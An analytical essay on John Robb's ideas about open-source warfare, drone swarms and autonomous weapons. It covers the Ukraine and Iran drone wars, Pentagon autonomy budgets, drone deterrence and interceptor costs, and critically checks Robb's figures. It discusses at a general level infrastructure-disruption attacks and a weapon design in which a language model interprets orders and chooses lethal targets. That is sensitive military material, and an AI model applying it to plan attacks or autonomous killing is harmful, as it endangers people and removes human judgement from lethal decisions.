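# John Robb on autonomous drones, drone swarms and AI-enabled warfare

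## Who is John Robb, and how did drones enter the theory of open-source warfare?

John Robb is an American military analyst who writes about how small groups, and lately weaker countries, use cheap technology to fight much stronger opponents. He started a blog called Global Guerrillas in 2004, collected its main ideas in the book *Brave New War* in 2007, and now publishes Global Guerrillas as a newsletter. By the summer of 2026 he was arguing there that drones had allowed Ukraine to hold off Russia, and Iran to hold off the United States. He had developed the theory behind that claim years earlier while watching the insurgency in Iraq, where the cheap weapon was the homemade bomb.

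Robb graduated from the US Air Force Academy in 1985, trained as a pilot and worked in counterterrorism with special operations forces before leaving the service in 1992. He then went into technology, working as an internet analyst at the research firm Forrester. CHDS's *Future of Warfare*, the page for a talk Robb gave at the Center for Homeland Defense and Security, calls him the first professional internet analyst. He later ran UserLand Software, which made early tools for writing blogs and subscribing to them. His software work probably influenced the theory more than his flying did, since its central term, open-source warfare, comes from the way scattered programmers build software together.

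### The theory

Robb starts with the economic observation that tools once held by governments and large firms are now on general sale, and that a small group can find information, suppliers and money across the world. He calls the result superempowerment, meaning that an individual or small group can use cheap, widely sold technology to do what once took a large organisation. In *The Coming Urban Terror*, a 2007 essay in City Journal, he wrote that the trend might continue until one man could wield the destructive power of a nation-state.

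Cheap tools would not defeat an army by themselves, so it matters where the group applies them. Cities depend on networks for electricity, fuel, water, transport and communications, and many of these networks have a few large hubs that serve many small clusters. Such networks cope well with random breakdowns, because most of the parts that fail are minor, but an attacker who targets the hubs can bring down the whole network. The networks also depend on one another, so a failure in one can spread to the next faster than its managers can respond. Robb calls attacks that exploit these weaknesses systems disruption. The point where a small attack sets off the cascade is the systempunkt, a play on *Schwerpunkt*, the German army's word for the place where an offensive concentrates its force. The City Journal essay describes an example from September 2004, when insurgents attacked a single oil pipeline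 that fed a power station and the electricity failed throughout Iraq. Robb has since scaled systems disruption up to a scenario in which a sudden attack on critical networks across the United States stops it from defending Taiwan.

To explain how the attackers survive against a modern military, Robb (2005) compared two official American figures in *The Open-Source War*, a *New York Times* op-ed. US forces said they were killing or capturing 1,000 to 3,000 insurgents a month, and they estimated the entire insurgency at 12,000 to 20,000 fighters. At those rates, the insurgency should have run out of people in four to twenty months, but the war was already two and a half years old. Robb wrote that either the insurgency was far bigger than the Pentagon thought, or it was a network of small independent groups that recombined after each loss. He based the rest of his argument on the second explanation.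 In open-source warfare, many independent groups share a loose goal and copy and improve one another's methods without a central command, so there is no headquarters to destroy. A better bomb design spreads through the insurgency faster than the army's procurement office can respond.

In his later writing, Robb describes this kind of learning in terms borrowed from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who saw conflict as a repeated loop of four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. The central step is orientation, the mental picture through which a person or organisation interprets events. On this view, an army that mistakes an open-source insurgency for an ordinary one, which could be defeated by killing its leaders and reducing its numbers, will keep choosing the wrong action however fast it moves.

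Robb's theory led him to misjudge the Iraqi insurgents in one respect. He saw few rifts among them and concluded that the United States could not split them by political means. But from late 2006, Sunni tribes in Anbar province turned on al-Qaeda in Iraq, with American backing and later American pay. This partly matched a recommendation in the same op-ed, to set militias against the insurgents, though Robb had Shiite and Kurdish militias in mind.

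Few parts of Robb's theory were new. Small Wars Journal's *Global Guerrillas* (2007), an admiring review of *Brave New War*, called the book a synthesis of several existing theories about how loose networks fight states. Robb mainly added the software analogy and the comparison between an attack's cost and the damage it causes.

### What a cheap attack buys

A June 2004 attack on Iraq's pipelines allows a rough check of that arithmetic. Saboteurs damaged two pipelines in the south and stopped the flow of oil to the Basra export terminal. An oil company spokesman estimated that repairs would take at least a week and that the country would lose $60 million a day (PBS, 2004), or at least $420 million in total. No figure for the attackers' spending was published, but Resilience quotes Robb's general figure of less than $2,000 for a small attack of this type. If the saboteurs spent $2,000 on each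 pipeline, Iraq lost about $105,000 for every dollar they spent, which is close to the 100,000-fold return that Robb claims in the same quotation.

The ratio is therefore plausible, though it makes the attack look more efficient than it was. Oil that stays in the ground for a week can still be sold later, so some of the "loss" is only a delay. The $2,000 also leaves out the inside knowledge the attackers needed, which is hard to buy. An energy consultant told the Los Angeles Times (*Oil Sabotage Threatens Iraq Economy, Rebuilding*) that a significant number of Iraq's own oil workers were passing information to the insurgents.

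By 2010 Robb's numbers had become much wilder. In an interview with Boing Boing (2010), he discussed MEND, an alliance of militant groups in Nigeria's oil-producing Niger Delta, one of whose leaders read his blog and had written to him. According to Robb, MEND took a million barrels a day off the market in 2007, the shortfall drove oil to $147 a barrel, high oil prices pushed American homeowners into default, and the financial crisis of 2008 followed. He said the attacks cost tens of thousands of dollars and caused tens of trillions in damage, a return he put at 1,000,000,000 per cent, though his own inputs give a figure a hundred times larger. The dates do not fit his account, because defaults on subprime mortgages were already climbing in 2007 and oil only reached $147 in July 2008. *Money for old rope?*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, likened the style of the interview to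 "a drunken gene-merge of Wired and Jane's" (a technology magazine and a publisher of defence handbooks).

Glenn Reynolds, a writer who shared much of Robb's outlook, made a more useful criticism when he reviewed *Brave New War* for City Journal. Reynolds argued that air forces have been trying to wreck enemy networks for nearly a century and have always found it harder than they expected, because the other side reroutes and repairs. Joyner (2007), in *New War and the Threat to Globalization*, asked Robb why nobody had blacked out an American city if a small group could do it so easily. Robb replied that after September 11, 2001, anything smaller would hurt al-Qaeda's "brand", and that the group had easier targets closer to home. That may well explain why al-Qaeda hadn't done it, but not why nobody else with a grievance and $2,000 had.

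### The drone forecasts

Robb did not mention drones in his 2005 op-ed or his 2007 essay. At the time, he expected biotechnology to put the means of mass destruction in private hands in less than a decade. No terrorist group released an engineered virus in that time. By late 2011, Robb was writing about drones as another way for private groups to gain such destructive power.

Robb's post *The Future of Drone Warfare* (2011) survives in a full repost on another blog, dated 21 December 2011. It opens by noting that more than half the graduates of the US Air Force's pilot school were going on to fly drones from a computer terminal. Robb, who had been through the school himself, doubted that an expensive year in real aircraft was the best preparation. Drone combat at the time meant a single machine loitering over a village in Pakistan while a pilot in Nevada held a cursor over a house. Robb expected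 this to change. Autopilots already cost less than $30, he wrote, so nearly everyone would soon have access to drones. He predicted that better software would let drones coordinate in swarms, with one person controlling hundreds or thousands. He also expected ordinary commercial chips to surpass the intelligence of a rat around 2018, which he took to mean that each drone could follow tactical instructions.

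Robb thought tactical video games like StarCraft would train drone commanders better than flying would. In StarCraft, each player builds an army and directs it from above in real time. The game's South Korean champions issued up to 400 commands a minute, practised for 10 to 12 hours a day, and had to climb a worldwide ladder of millions of players to reach the top. Robb ruled out first-person shooters, where the player looks through the eyes of one soldier.

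In another post, written in January 2012 and quoted in P2P Foundation Wiki's *Autonomous Drones*, Robb discussed a Northrop Grumman aircraft that could fly without a pilot and carry 4,500 pounds of weapons. He expected such a machine to make its own decisions to kill, and eventually to serve as the "Queen" for thousands of smaller drones that it would release over a city. He granted that small groups could assemble cheap versions, but worried more about governments automating repression.

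Fifteen years later, Robb's predictions have a mixed record, and those about price and numbers have come true most clearly. According to *Stronger together* (2026), small quadcopters cause most battlefield casualties in Ukraine. In *Drone Hedgehogs*, Robb (2026) puts Ukrainian production at about 7 million drones a year, most of them short-range. It hardly matters at such volumes whether an autopilot costs $30 or several times that.

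No commander has yet controlled a thousand drones alone in war. *Stronger together* reports that even the smallest drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it, unless it flies a preprogrammed path. Bolen (2025), in *Achtung—Swarm!*, a US Army major's proposal for dedicated swarm units, likewise finds that armies have so far used drones one at a time or in small groups. Experiments have gone further. Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm* describes a demonstration in which one operator directed 130 robots. That is close to Robb's "hundreds", but the robots did not face enemy fire or radio jamming. Robb gives a much smaller number for software in *Locking Down Autonomy*, a newsletter post of June 2026, where he estimates that the best programmers can comfortably oversee three to five autonomous AI systems at once.

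Robb's StarCraft comparison has held up well for the screens used to control drone swarms, but so far poorly for what many drone pilots do. The operator of the 130 robots wore a headset that showed them on a three-dimensional map, much like the view in a strategy game. Krishnan and Ting (2026) describe an Android interface for drone swarms that they modelled on StarCraft II in 2014, in which the user selects a group of drones and then gives it an order. Yet many of the small drones over Ukraine are FPV (first-person view) drones, which a remote pilot steers using video from the drone's camera. This is much closer to the kind of game Robb ruled out than to StarCraft.

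The rat comparison can't be scored because there is no agreed way to measure a chip against an animal. Large drones exist, as do drones that carry others, but no air force has publicly shown a queen, an aircraft that makes decisions for thousands of smaller ones.

### Elkus's objection

Adam Elkus responded to Robb's StarCraft post in *Master and (Drone) Commander?*, an essay on the strategy blog Zenpundit. The essay is undated, but readers' comments beneath it link to articles from June and August 2013. Elkus admired Robb's writing on swarms and accepted StarCraft as a picture of one part of future war, but he thought it left out too much.

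StarCraft rewards a player for preparing an army efficiently and then handling it with great skill. The preparation is predictable enough that programmers have used an algorithm to find the best order in which to build things. The game contains little strategy, which Elkus defines as "translating organized violence into political payoff". The designers have already decided who is fighting and what counts as winning, so players don't have to consider whether the war is worth fighting, or whether arming in self-defence will frighten a neighbour into attacking. Elkus compared StarCraft matches to fights in the Roman Colosseum rather than to a Roman army on campaign. He also saw a practical conflict between the speed of machine tactics and the slowness of political judgement, and recalled the Cold War officers who received faulty warnings of attack and chose not to launch nuclear weapons. In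 a comment below the essay, a reader who signed as carl objected that small drones fly badly in wind and snow, and that an enemy can block their radio signals.

Robb had faced a version of the political objection in the 2007 interview, before drones entered the debate. Joyner pointed out that Saddam Hussein's guerrilla war had failed to restore him to power, and that Osama bin Laden was no nearer to his stated aims. Robb answered that most groups fighting states were gaining autonomy and wealth, but that the groups in an open-source insurgency tend to cancel out one another's political goals because none is large enough to dictate to the rest. That concedes much of what Elkus would later argue, since nobody can trade an insurgency's violence for a settlement without being able to speak for it.

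Robb's later work better explains how violence can lead to a political result, largely because it deals with states. Iran and Ukraine have governments, which can agree to stop shooting in return for something. Robb describes a "drone hedgehog" as a country that uses massed drones both to slow an invader and to strike far beyond its own borders. The long-range strikes hit targets such as oil facilities, shipping or a capital city, doing damage every day until the larger enemy would rather end the war. His idea of drone deterrence applies the same reasoning earlier, to keep an enemy from escalating. His account of how guerrilla groups might use violence to get a political result is available only to paying subscribers.

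But this route does not always work, as Robb's own two cases show. In his telling, Donald Trump withdrew when losses mounted, while Vladimir Putin stayed in. The number of drones cannot explain that difference. It must depend on how much each leader wanted what he was fighting for and what he could bear to lose at home, and Elkus found both factors missing from StarCraft.

Elkus's worry about speed also stands. In *Locking Down Autonomy*, Robb describes office work in which the human supplies the orientation. The AI finishes a task, then its user checks the result, makes adjustments and assigns the next one. If armies divided the labour in the same way, political judgement would come in only between launches, and the more a weapon could do on its own, the more would happen before anyone could reconsider.

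## What does Robb mean by an autonomous weapon, and how close are such weapons?

Writers on drones use "autonomous" for anything from an autopilot that holds a course to a machine that decides whom to kill. Robb (2025), in *Autonomous Weapons*, reserves the term for weapons that can find their own way through complex surroundings, get past defences to attack a suitable target, and carry out general orders while adapting to whatever they meet. By that standard, the drones over Ukraine are semi-autonomous, because software does some of the work but a person still directs them.

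The Pentagon's definition is broader than Robb's. Under Directive 3000.09, its policy on these weapons, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A drone that attacks anything shaped like a tank would meet that definition but not Robb's, because it can't understand an order.

### Three AIs in one weapon

Robb thinks an autonomous weapon needs three AIs. The first handles navigation, and companies are already developing it for civilian vehicles. The second is purely military and is trained to survive under fire, counter defences and attack the targets it identifies, which Robb likens to muscle memory. The third is a modified large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It takes spoken or written "mission orders", which state what a commander wants to achieve and leave the method to whoever carries them out. This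 model would run Boyd's entire loop, including orientation.

Suppose a commander orders some drones to keep supplies out of a town until Friday. The navigation AI can get them to the road, and the combat AI can spot a truck and dodge the gun on its roof. If the enemy switches to boats, the drones rely on the language model to work out that boats now matter, because the other two systems can't.

Robb expects the language model to be the hardest part to build. Civilian vehicles will eventually have similar but less advanced models (he imagines a Tesla robotaxi with a trained version of the chatbot Grok), so the military can't count on buying what it needs ready-made. The model also needs a mental picture that lasts from one session to the next and improves with experience, as a recruit's does. Robb thinks the company that builds such a model will probably do far better than today's big AI firms.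 He doesn't discuss testing, which is also difficult. A simulator can score whether a drone survived and hit the truck, but scoring whether it did what the commander meant is much harder.

### Robb's bets on AI

Robb's design assumes that AI will become a commodity, with many interchangeable models available, some of them open source. He also expects better hardware to let several of these models run on the weapon itself. He sees no need to wait for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any mental task. He suspects that AGI may be a dead end, and that it would suit research better than work in the physical world anyway.

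Robb's assumption that AI would become a commodity has held up best. As of late 2026, the best downloadable models trail the leading closed ones by only months.

AI models can run on the weapon itself, within limits. A model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training), stored at four bits each, takes up 4 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. The strongest models are far larger and run in data centres. Robb also wants several models to run at once, powered by the same battery that keeps the drone in the air. A boat or a truck has more room. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) includes $46 billion for government AI computing, part of it for computers in containers that can move with the forces. If the drones' AI runs in those containers, the drones will again need a radio link, which an enemy can jam.

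Language models have improved a great deal since October 2025 at doing long tasks without help, especially in software and mathematics. That makes Robb's "dead end" for AGI look less likely, but it supports his view that existing methods could go much further. However, a programmer can run code to see whether it works, while a drone that misreads an order may get no correction until it has killed someone.

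If the design works, Robb expects improvements that used to take years to take weeks, and eventually days. Engineers would develop a new ability in field tests or in a simulator that models battlefield physics, then send it to weapons already in service. He wants a national programme to build the simulators. Ukraine already develops weapons at something like this speed, though without full autonomy. Daily Maverick's *Crossed wires* (2026) reports that Brave1, the government's platform for connecting inventors with the military, aims to turn prototypes into usable weapons within weeks.

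Robb also wants soldiers to treat the AIs as crew members. People would supply the limits, values and direction for improvement. Because military crews communicate in standard ways, an AI could move from one human teammate to another without starting again. He argues that the more human its language and personality, the more easily soldiers could train it and learn to trust it. This last claim is the most doubtful. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, worried less in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* about killer drones than about generals who trust their dashboards too much. An AI with a likeable personality would presumably be even easier to trust too much.

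### What the drones over Ukraine can do

In early 2025, drones in Ukraine could do little on their own. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, told Nover in *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that nobody had yet deployed "killer robots" there. Software has since taken over more of the work, but the abilities gained vary from drone to drone.

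The most common form of autonomy is final-approach guidance, in which software steers the drone into its target after the pilot loses contact. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian FPV team from late 2024 to early 2025, was disillusioned because radio jamming so often cut the link between pilot and drone. Axe (2026) reports in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that AI has since largely solved this problem. Ukraine began fitting the software to short-range FPVs on a large scale in 2025. The pilot still finds the target, and the software steers only for the last few seconds.

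In 2026 AI targeting spread to fixed-wing drones that hunt supply convoys up to about 150 miles from the front. Recognising a truck is harder than steering towards one a pilot has already picked, and it matters more at this range, where keeping a radio link is difficult. Axe thinks these drones may prove decisive. They began hitting Russian convoys relentlessly that spring, and Ukraine makes tens of thousands of them a year. They are probably the closest weapons in regular use to Robb's combat AI, though people still choose the kind of target and the area.

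Software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer lets drones work together, and reported missions have used small swarms of three to eight. A larger swarm is not necessarily more autonomous, because drones can coordinate without choosing their own targets, and a drone flying alone can choose a target.

Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* cites a 2026 New Scientist report that Ukraine had tested quadcopters two years earlier that switched into a mode called "Terminator" after launch, then searched for and attacked targets unsupervised. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it. In an earlier summary of the report, Small Wars Journal said the developer was building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that would need people only for the last step. If the test happened as described, the quadcopters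 met the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon but not Robb's, because they had one fixed job and could not understand a different one.

Ukraine officially says it fields no weapon that selects and attacks targets without human involvement. Small Wars Journal adds that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of interception, which is hard to reconcile with the guidance software that Axe describes. Perhaps the rule requires a human to approve the strike but allows software to steer. If not, practice no longer follows the rule.

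People still decide when to launch, where to send the drones and what they may attack, and they usually pick the individual target too. SLDinfo's *Lessons from the Drone Wars* (2026) likewise describes most "autonomous" systems as really automated or collaborative. Robb has since used the term more loosely. In July 2026 he called drones "a subset of autonomous weapons" and credited "cheap autonomous weapons" with upending the world's balance of power. Hardly any of the drones in those wars would meet his 2025 definition.

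### The concept paper and the $54.6 billion

Robb argued for autonomous weapons inside the Pentagon long before Ukraine's drones became famous. In *Embracing Autonomy* (April 2026), he recalls that in 2016, as an outside expert for the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officer, he wrote a paper on the future of drones in war. The paper explained what autonomy was and how it would change fighting, command, training and weapons development.

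By Robb's account, officials gradually weakened the paper through revisions rather than attacking it outright. Those without a technical background called it science fiction, while technical staff said the weapons would be impossible to build or of little use. Others warned that a passage would annoy a particular general or threaten an expensive weapons programme. Many objected to the word "autonomy" because they took it to mean that people would no longer be central to war, which Robb says it doesn't. He thinks the paper still started a conversation, as the Chairman probably wanted. He kept writing about the subject in posts such as *The Automated Killing Fields* and *A Contested World*.

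*Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, raises a more serious concern than the officials' unease about the word. It argues that Western countries put too much faith in unmanned systems and too little in large numbers of soldiers, and that wars between machines would be easier to start and harder to finish.

Robb believes a large bureaucracy changes its orientation only after a failure too big to ignore. He saw such a change in April 2026, weeks after the ceasefire in the Iran war, when the Trump administration proposed raising the budget of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) from $225 million to $54.6 billion. He said the Pentagon went from timid exploration to a chaotic embrace "nearly overnight".

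His figures are right. DefenseScoop found the same jump in a Pentagon research budget document, from $225.9 million to as much as $54.6 billion, or about 240 times as much. But the two numbers don't measure the same thing. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brings "all unmanned efforts" together for the first time, including purchases, training and upkeep. The Department of War also describes the $53.6 billion that makes up nearly all of it as a "multi-year investment". It divides the money as follows:

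| Purpose | $ billion | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Buying unmanned systems | 16.85 | 31% |
| Defending against enemy drones | 14.40 | 27% |
| Logistics under attack | 13.53 | 25% |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.50 | 8% |
| Personnel, training and support | 4.32 | 8% |

Only the $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy goes mainly to the kind of software Robb has in mind. It covers "intent-based tasking", which sounds much like his mission orders. Far more money goes to buying drones and defending against hostile ones.

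The change was also less sudden than Robb suggests. Defense One (2026) traces it to Replicator, a 2023 programme to field large numbers of cheap drones against China. Replicator struggled, and the Pentagon folded it into DAWG in late 2025, before the Iran war. The war may well explain the size of the request, but the Pentagon had already accepted that it needed cheap drones.

Congress has so far been much less enthusiastic about the money. The administration put all but $1 billion of it into a reconciliation bill, a one-off package outside the regular annual budget. In September, DAWG's director, Lieutenant General Steven Marks, said he did not know whether the group would get the full amount and that he feared losing momentum if it got nothing, according to Breaking Defense's *'Truly concerns me': DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill 'momentum'* (2026). By 19 November, Mike Rogers,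 the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, was saying a $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

The regular spending bills offer much less. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Defense Subcommittee Bill Summary* gives DAWG $1 billion. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the bill it unveiled in November, adds $3 billion. If that is added to the $1 billion in the regular request, the group would get $4 billion, about 18 times its 2026 budget but only 7 per cent of what the administration wanted. The senators object mainly to the method of funding. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that companies won't invest in production without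 steady yearly funding, and notes that almost a year after Congress passed the last one-off package, the government had committed only half of its money.

The same doubt applies to a new Autonomous Warfare Command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth plans. In June, a Senate committee backed a command for robotic warfare under a four-star general, Novelly (2026) reported in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*. But the start-up money for Hegseth's command was also to come from the reconciliation bill, according to Myers (2026) in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*.

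A better sign of a changed orientation would be the Pentagon giving up other weapons programmes. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon's $350 Billion Reconciliation Request*, one official asked how many "exquisite" weapons the department would sacrifice for cheap autonomous ones if the bill failed. Asking for new money is easier because it threatens none of the programmes whose defenders criticised Robb's paper in detail.

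### Should the United States skip today's drones?

In October 2025, Robb advised the United States to stop trying to catch up. He wrote that it had no domestic drone industry, that China outproduced it a thousand to one, and that a few billion dollars for defence contractors would not change that. He proposed first building a commercial autonomy industry for land, sea, air and space, and then inventing an autonomous weapon from scratch.

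Jajcay's experience gives this some support. An army that had filled its warehouses with his type of drone in 2024 would have owned a lot of easily jammed aircraft a year later. Marks describes a related problem at a special forces unit he visited in Alabama, which was using six to eight different systems, each requiring its own skills. He wants to settle on one or two. Buying more drones before doing that could make the problem worse.

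Ukraine got its AI-guided drones by adding software to aircraft it was already mass-producing (about 4.5 million a year by 2025, according to Daily Maverick, while Robb says it was using 10,000 a month). Programmers learn from daily use how Russian jamming currently affects the drones. The Department of War similarly wants its autonomy software to mature "while being exercised against real systems". Robb would do much of this work in simulators, but somebody has to collect the data that makes a simulator realistic. His belief in software upgrades also weakens his case for waiting. If existing weapons can gain new abilities with little change to their hardware, a drone bought today can improve too, provided it has a decent camera and spare computing power.

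Autonomy would make China's factories matter more. The supply of trained people now limits how many drones an army can fly. If drones needed far fewer people, the limit would be the number of drones, and the country that built the most would gain the most. The United States could offset China's manufacturing advantage only with much better software, but Robb expects AI to become a commodity.

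## Why does Robb think cheap drones let weaker countries hold off stronger ones?

Robb thinks cheap drones let weaker countries hold off stronger ones by giving them precision strike, the ability to hit a chosen target from a distance. This used to require missiles and aircraft that only rich states could afford.

Robb made an early version of this argument in 2023, after Ukrainian drones hit seven targets in one night in late August. He expected future proxy conflicts and civil wars to combine trenches, drones and online warfare. On 28 August the Pentagon announced its Replicator programme. The Lowy Institute discussed the announcement alongside a Ukrainian attack in which cardboard drones may have destroyed several jets inside Russia. Robb predicted that Replicator's drones would go first to Ukraine for live testing and then, if they worked, to Taiwan. Ukraine came to rely mostly on its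 own factories instead. Most of the drones those factories were building in 2025 were models that had not existed a year earlier, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Robb's prediction of trenches and drones fits the war in Ukraine well, but in Iran, his other main case, the two sides have fought mainly in the air and at sea.

### The Iran forecast

The United States and Israel began the Iran war on 28 February 2026 with strikes that killed senior Iranian leaders. Almost immediately, Robb (2026) argued in *The Disruption Doctrine* that Washington had made systems disruption national policy, treating a country's rulers as the critical points in the network. He described such strikes as safe for the attacker and said the United States could repeat them with "very little delay or expense".

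Later in the same essay, he forecast that Iran would respond by using drones to make the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf, too risky for commercial ships, as the Houthis had done in the Red Sea. Iran would not need a blockade to do this. Robb thought a sustained loss of even 5 per cent of the oil supply could push prices high enough to cause a global recession. He also expected attacks on the small Gulf states, where a few strikes might scare off the foreign workers those states depend on.

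A month later, in *Reorienting the Iran War*, Robb described a failed campaign. Iran's decentralised defences had survived the loss of its leaders, and much of its drone stockpile and production had survived too. Iran had kept the strait shut for a month. The United States was short of interceptors and had found that it could not force the strait open under constant drone attack. Robb blamed the Pentagon's orientation, since its planners had assumed that Iran's leadership would collapse under bombing and that navies and air forces mattered far more than drones.

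Robb was right about the shipping, and for the right reason, but wrong to think the attack would be cheap. His March essay is inconsistent, because an attack that provokes the closure of the world's main oil route is expensive. He made the claim in his own voice, though he may partly have been describing how the strategy looked from Washington. He should also have seen the problem from his older theory, in which he argued that Iraq's insurgents survived because they had no headquarters to destroy. By April he was saying much the same about Iran.

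In the April post he also claimed that drone attacks were doing "tens of billions" of dollars of damage to the global economy every day. That looks far too high. The strait carried a fifth of the world's oil before the war (Tan, 2026, *Vessels trickle through Strait of Hormuz as Middle East conflict persists*). That is about 20 million barrels a day, worth $2 billion at $100 a barrel. Lost gas, lost fertiliser and higher prices add to the total, though much of what importers lose to higher prices goes to exporters elsewhere. Damage of $20 billion a day would be roughly 6 per cent of world output.

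### Drone deterrence

Robb's main example of drone deterrence, in which a weaker country threatens damaging drone and missile attacks to prevent escalation, is Iran's response to an Israeli attack in March 2026. On 18 March, Israel bombed the processing plants of Iran's South Pars gas field, the first strike of the war on energy production. The next day, Iran hit Ras Laffan in Qatar, the world's largest liquefied natural gas export complex, and oil and gas facilities in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait. Qatar said it had lost 17 per cent of its export capacity for three to five years. Robb says the United States and the Gulf states then publicly threatened Iran but privately pressed Israel to leave energy production alone. He concluded that Iran had set a limit on the war, although it had already lost most of its air force and navy.

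Robb draws on Thomas Schelling, the American economist who worked out much of the theory of deterrence during the Cold War. He lists five of Schelling's concepts but reserves his detailed application to Iran for paying subscribers. The exchange fits the list fairly well:

- **Credibility:** the enemy must believe the threat, and Iran had shown that it could hit Ras Laffan.
- **Commitment:** the response must follow once the enemy crosses the line, and Iran's came within a day.
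- **Chance:** an enemy who tests the limit may set off something worse by accident. Iran's decentralised command made that more likely.
- **Manipulation of risk:** each side uses limited strikes to show that it is serious.
- **Reassurance:** the enemy must expect to be spared if it holds back. Iran had not attacked energy production until Israel did.

The limit held for a while. Grey Swan, the investment newsletter that reprints Robb's essays, reported that on 23 March Trump ordered a five-day pause in strikes on Iranian power plants and energy infrastructure. But direct negotiations were beginning then, so fear of another Ras Laffan may not have been the only reason. *Tehran’s New Weapon Is Not a Bomb. It Is an Invoice* (Ghosh, 2026) cites US Central Command figures showing that, by late July, more than 30 Iranian-directed drones had attacked American forces and Saudi energy installations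 within a week. *Hormuz traffic dips to lowest since May after US, Iranian strikes* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the United States attacked three Iranian oil tankers on 5 September and Iran retaliated against shipping. Any remaining limit was therefore much narrower than a general truce on energy.

Deterrence had also failed on the first day. Robb thinks the United States would probably not have attacked if its leaders had known that Iran would close the strait. He may be right, but Iran had threatened to close it for decades. If nobody takes a drone force seriously until it has been used, it will deter a second attack better than the first.

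Schelling distinguished deterrence, which keeps an enemy from acting, from compellence, which makes an enemy do something. He thought compellence was usually harder because the enemy has to give way visibly. Getting Israel to leave gas fields alone was deterrence, but keeping the strait closed until Washington meets a list of demands is compellence, and it has not worked after nine months.

### The drone hedgehog

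In July, Robb combined the lessons of both wars in the idea of the drone hedgehog. A hedgehog is an old defensive formation of scattered strongholds that support one another, so an attacker who hits one takes fire from the rest. Robb's version covers a whole country and has three parts.

The first is a network of launch sites that can survive invasion and bombing. Ukraine protects its sites with masses of short-range drones that slow Russian ground attacks and hit supply lines. Iran relies more on tunnels, dispersal and decentralised command. Robb credits Iran's drones with ending American plans to land on islands near the strait.

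The second part is mass production. Both countries build many simple weapons and then improve them, rather than perfecting a few expensive ones. They buy the chips, motors and batteries from China, which Robb says will sell to anyone, including both sides in a war. China could stop selling, so the hedgehog is not fully independent.

The third part, the "quills", is the long-range strikes. These matter most politically, because slowing an invasion gives the invader little reason to stop. They can also do far more damage than the drones' explosives could alone. In September 2024, Ukrainian special forces used drones to attack a Russian arsenal near Staraia Toropa, a few days after attacking another at Toropets, about 500 kilometres from Ukraine. In *Drones Are Not Artillery Yet*, Boothe blamed the explosions near Staraia Toropa on munitions left in the open.

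### How good are Robb's numbers?

On the day Robb published his figure of about 7 million Ukrainian drones a year, President Volodymyr Zelensky said the country was making 10 million a year and aimed for 20 million with foreign support (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Zelensky was asking for money, which gave him a reason to choose a high number. Robb's figure is plausible and may have been a few months old.

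The figure of 10,000 drones a month that accompanied Robb's October 2025 essay is much harder to explain, because Ukraine produced about 4.5 million drones that year, or 375,000 a month. In 2023, the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing 10,000 a month, according to The Washington Post's *The Ukraine war is revolutionizing military technology. Whoever masters it wins* (2023). The 2025 figure probably repeats that two-year-old estimate but describes the drones as used rather than lost.

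Robb credits Iran with 80,000 to 120,000 drones a year, or roughly 220 to 330 a day, but cites no source. No independent count appears to be public. The total also includes what he calls "ballistic drones", which most people would call ballistic missiles. His March post on deterrence listed drones and ballistic missiles separately. Combining them matters because ballistic missiles are an older and much more expensive technology, and their successes now count as successes for drones.

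Robb says that drones have cut Russian advances to 50 to 90 metres a day, or 18 to 33 kilometres a year. He doesn't say which part of the front or which months he means, so the range is hard to check. Drones also can't be the only reason that advances are slow. Ukraine's own offensive in 2023 moved at roughly 150 to 250 metres a day, based on RUSI figures cited in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drones on the Front Line for Ukraine’s Counteroffensive*. That is faster than Robb's range but still slow, and both sides had far fewer drones then.

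A common estimate attributes about 70 per cent of casualties in Ukraine to drones. *Stronger together* also finds that small quadcopters cause most casualties there, but the exact share is uncertain because drones film their own attacks, which makes their kills easier to record than those of artillery. The Taipei Times notes that Ukraine also ranks its units by verified drone kills, which gives crews a strong reason to record every one. If a shell wounds a soldier and a drone then kills him, the drone will probably get the credit.

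### What it costs to shoot one down

Typical public estimates put the cost of an Iranian Shahed-type attack drone at $35,000 and a Patriot interceptor missile at $4 million. At those prices, a defender who fires one Patriot at each drone spends about $114 for every dollar the attacker spends, or about $229 if crews fire two to be safe.

This assumes that every drone needs a Patriot, which is the worst case for the defender. Armies try to save Patriots for ballistic missiles and use guns, jamming and cheaper missiles against drones. In 2023 the Washington Post described drones as slow, noisy and easy to bring down by such means. Ukraine now also has interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars. Using three $3,000 interceptors to stop one Shahed would cost $9,000, about a quarter of what the attacker paid. Vernon writes in *Fighting for Survival* that Russia has responded by making many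 of its drones fly higher and faster. The defender's cost advantage may therefore not last.

The price comparison also leaves out the value of what the drone would have hit. A $4 million missile that saved part of Ras Laffan would have been well worth its price. Robb's point about the shortage of interceptors is therefore stronger than the argument from price, because a rich country can afford to spend more than its attacker on each shot but can still run out of missiles.

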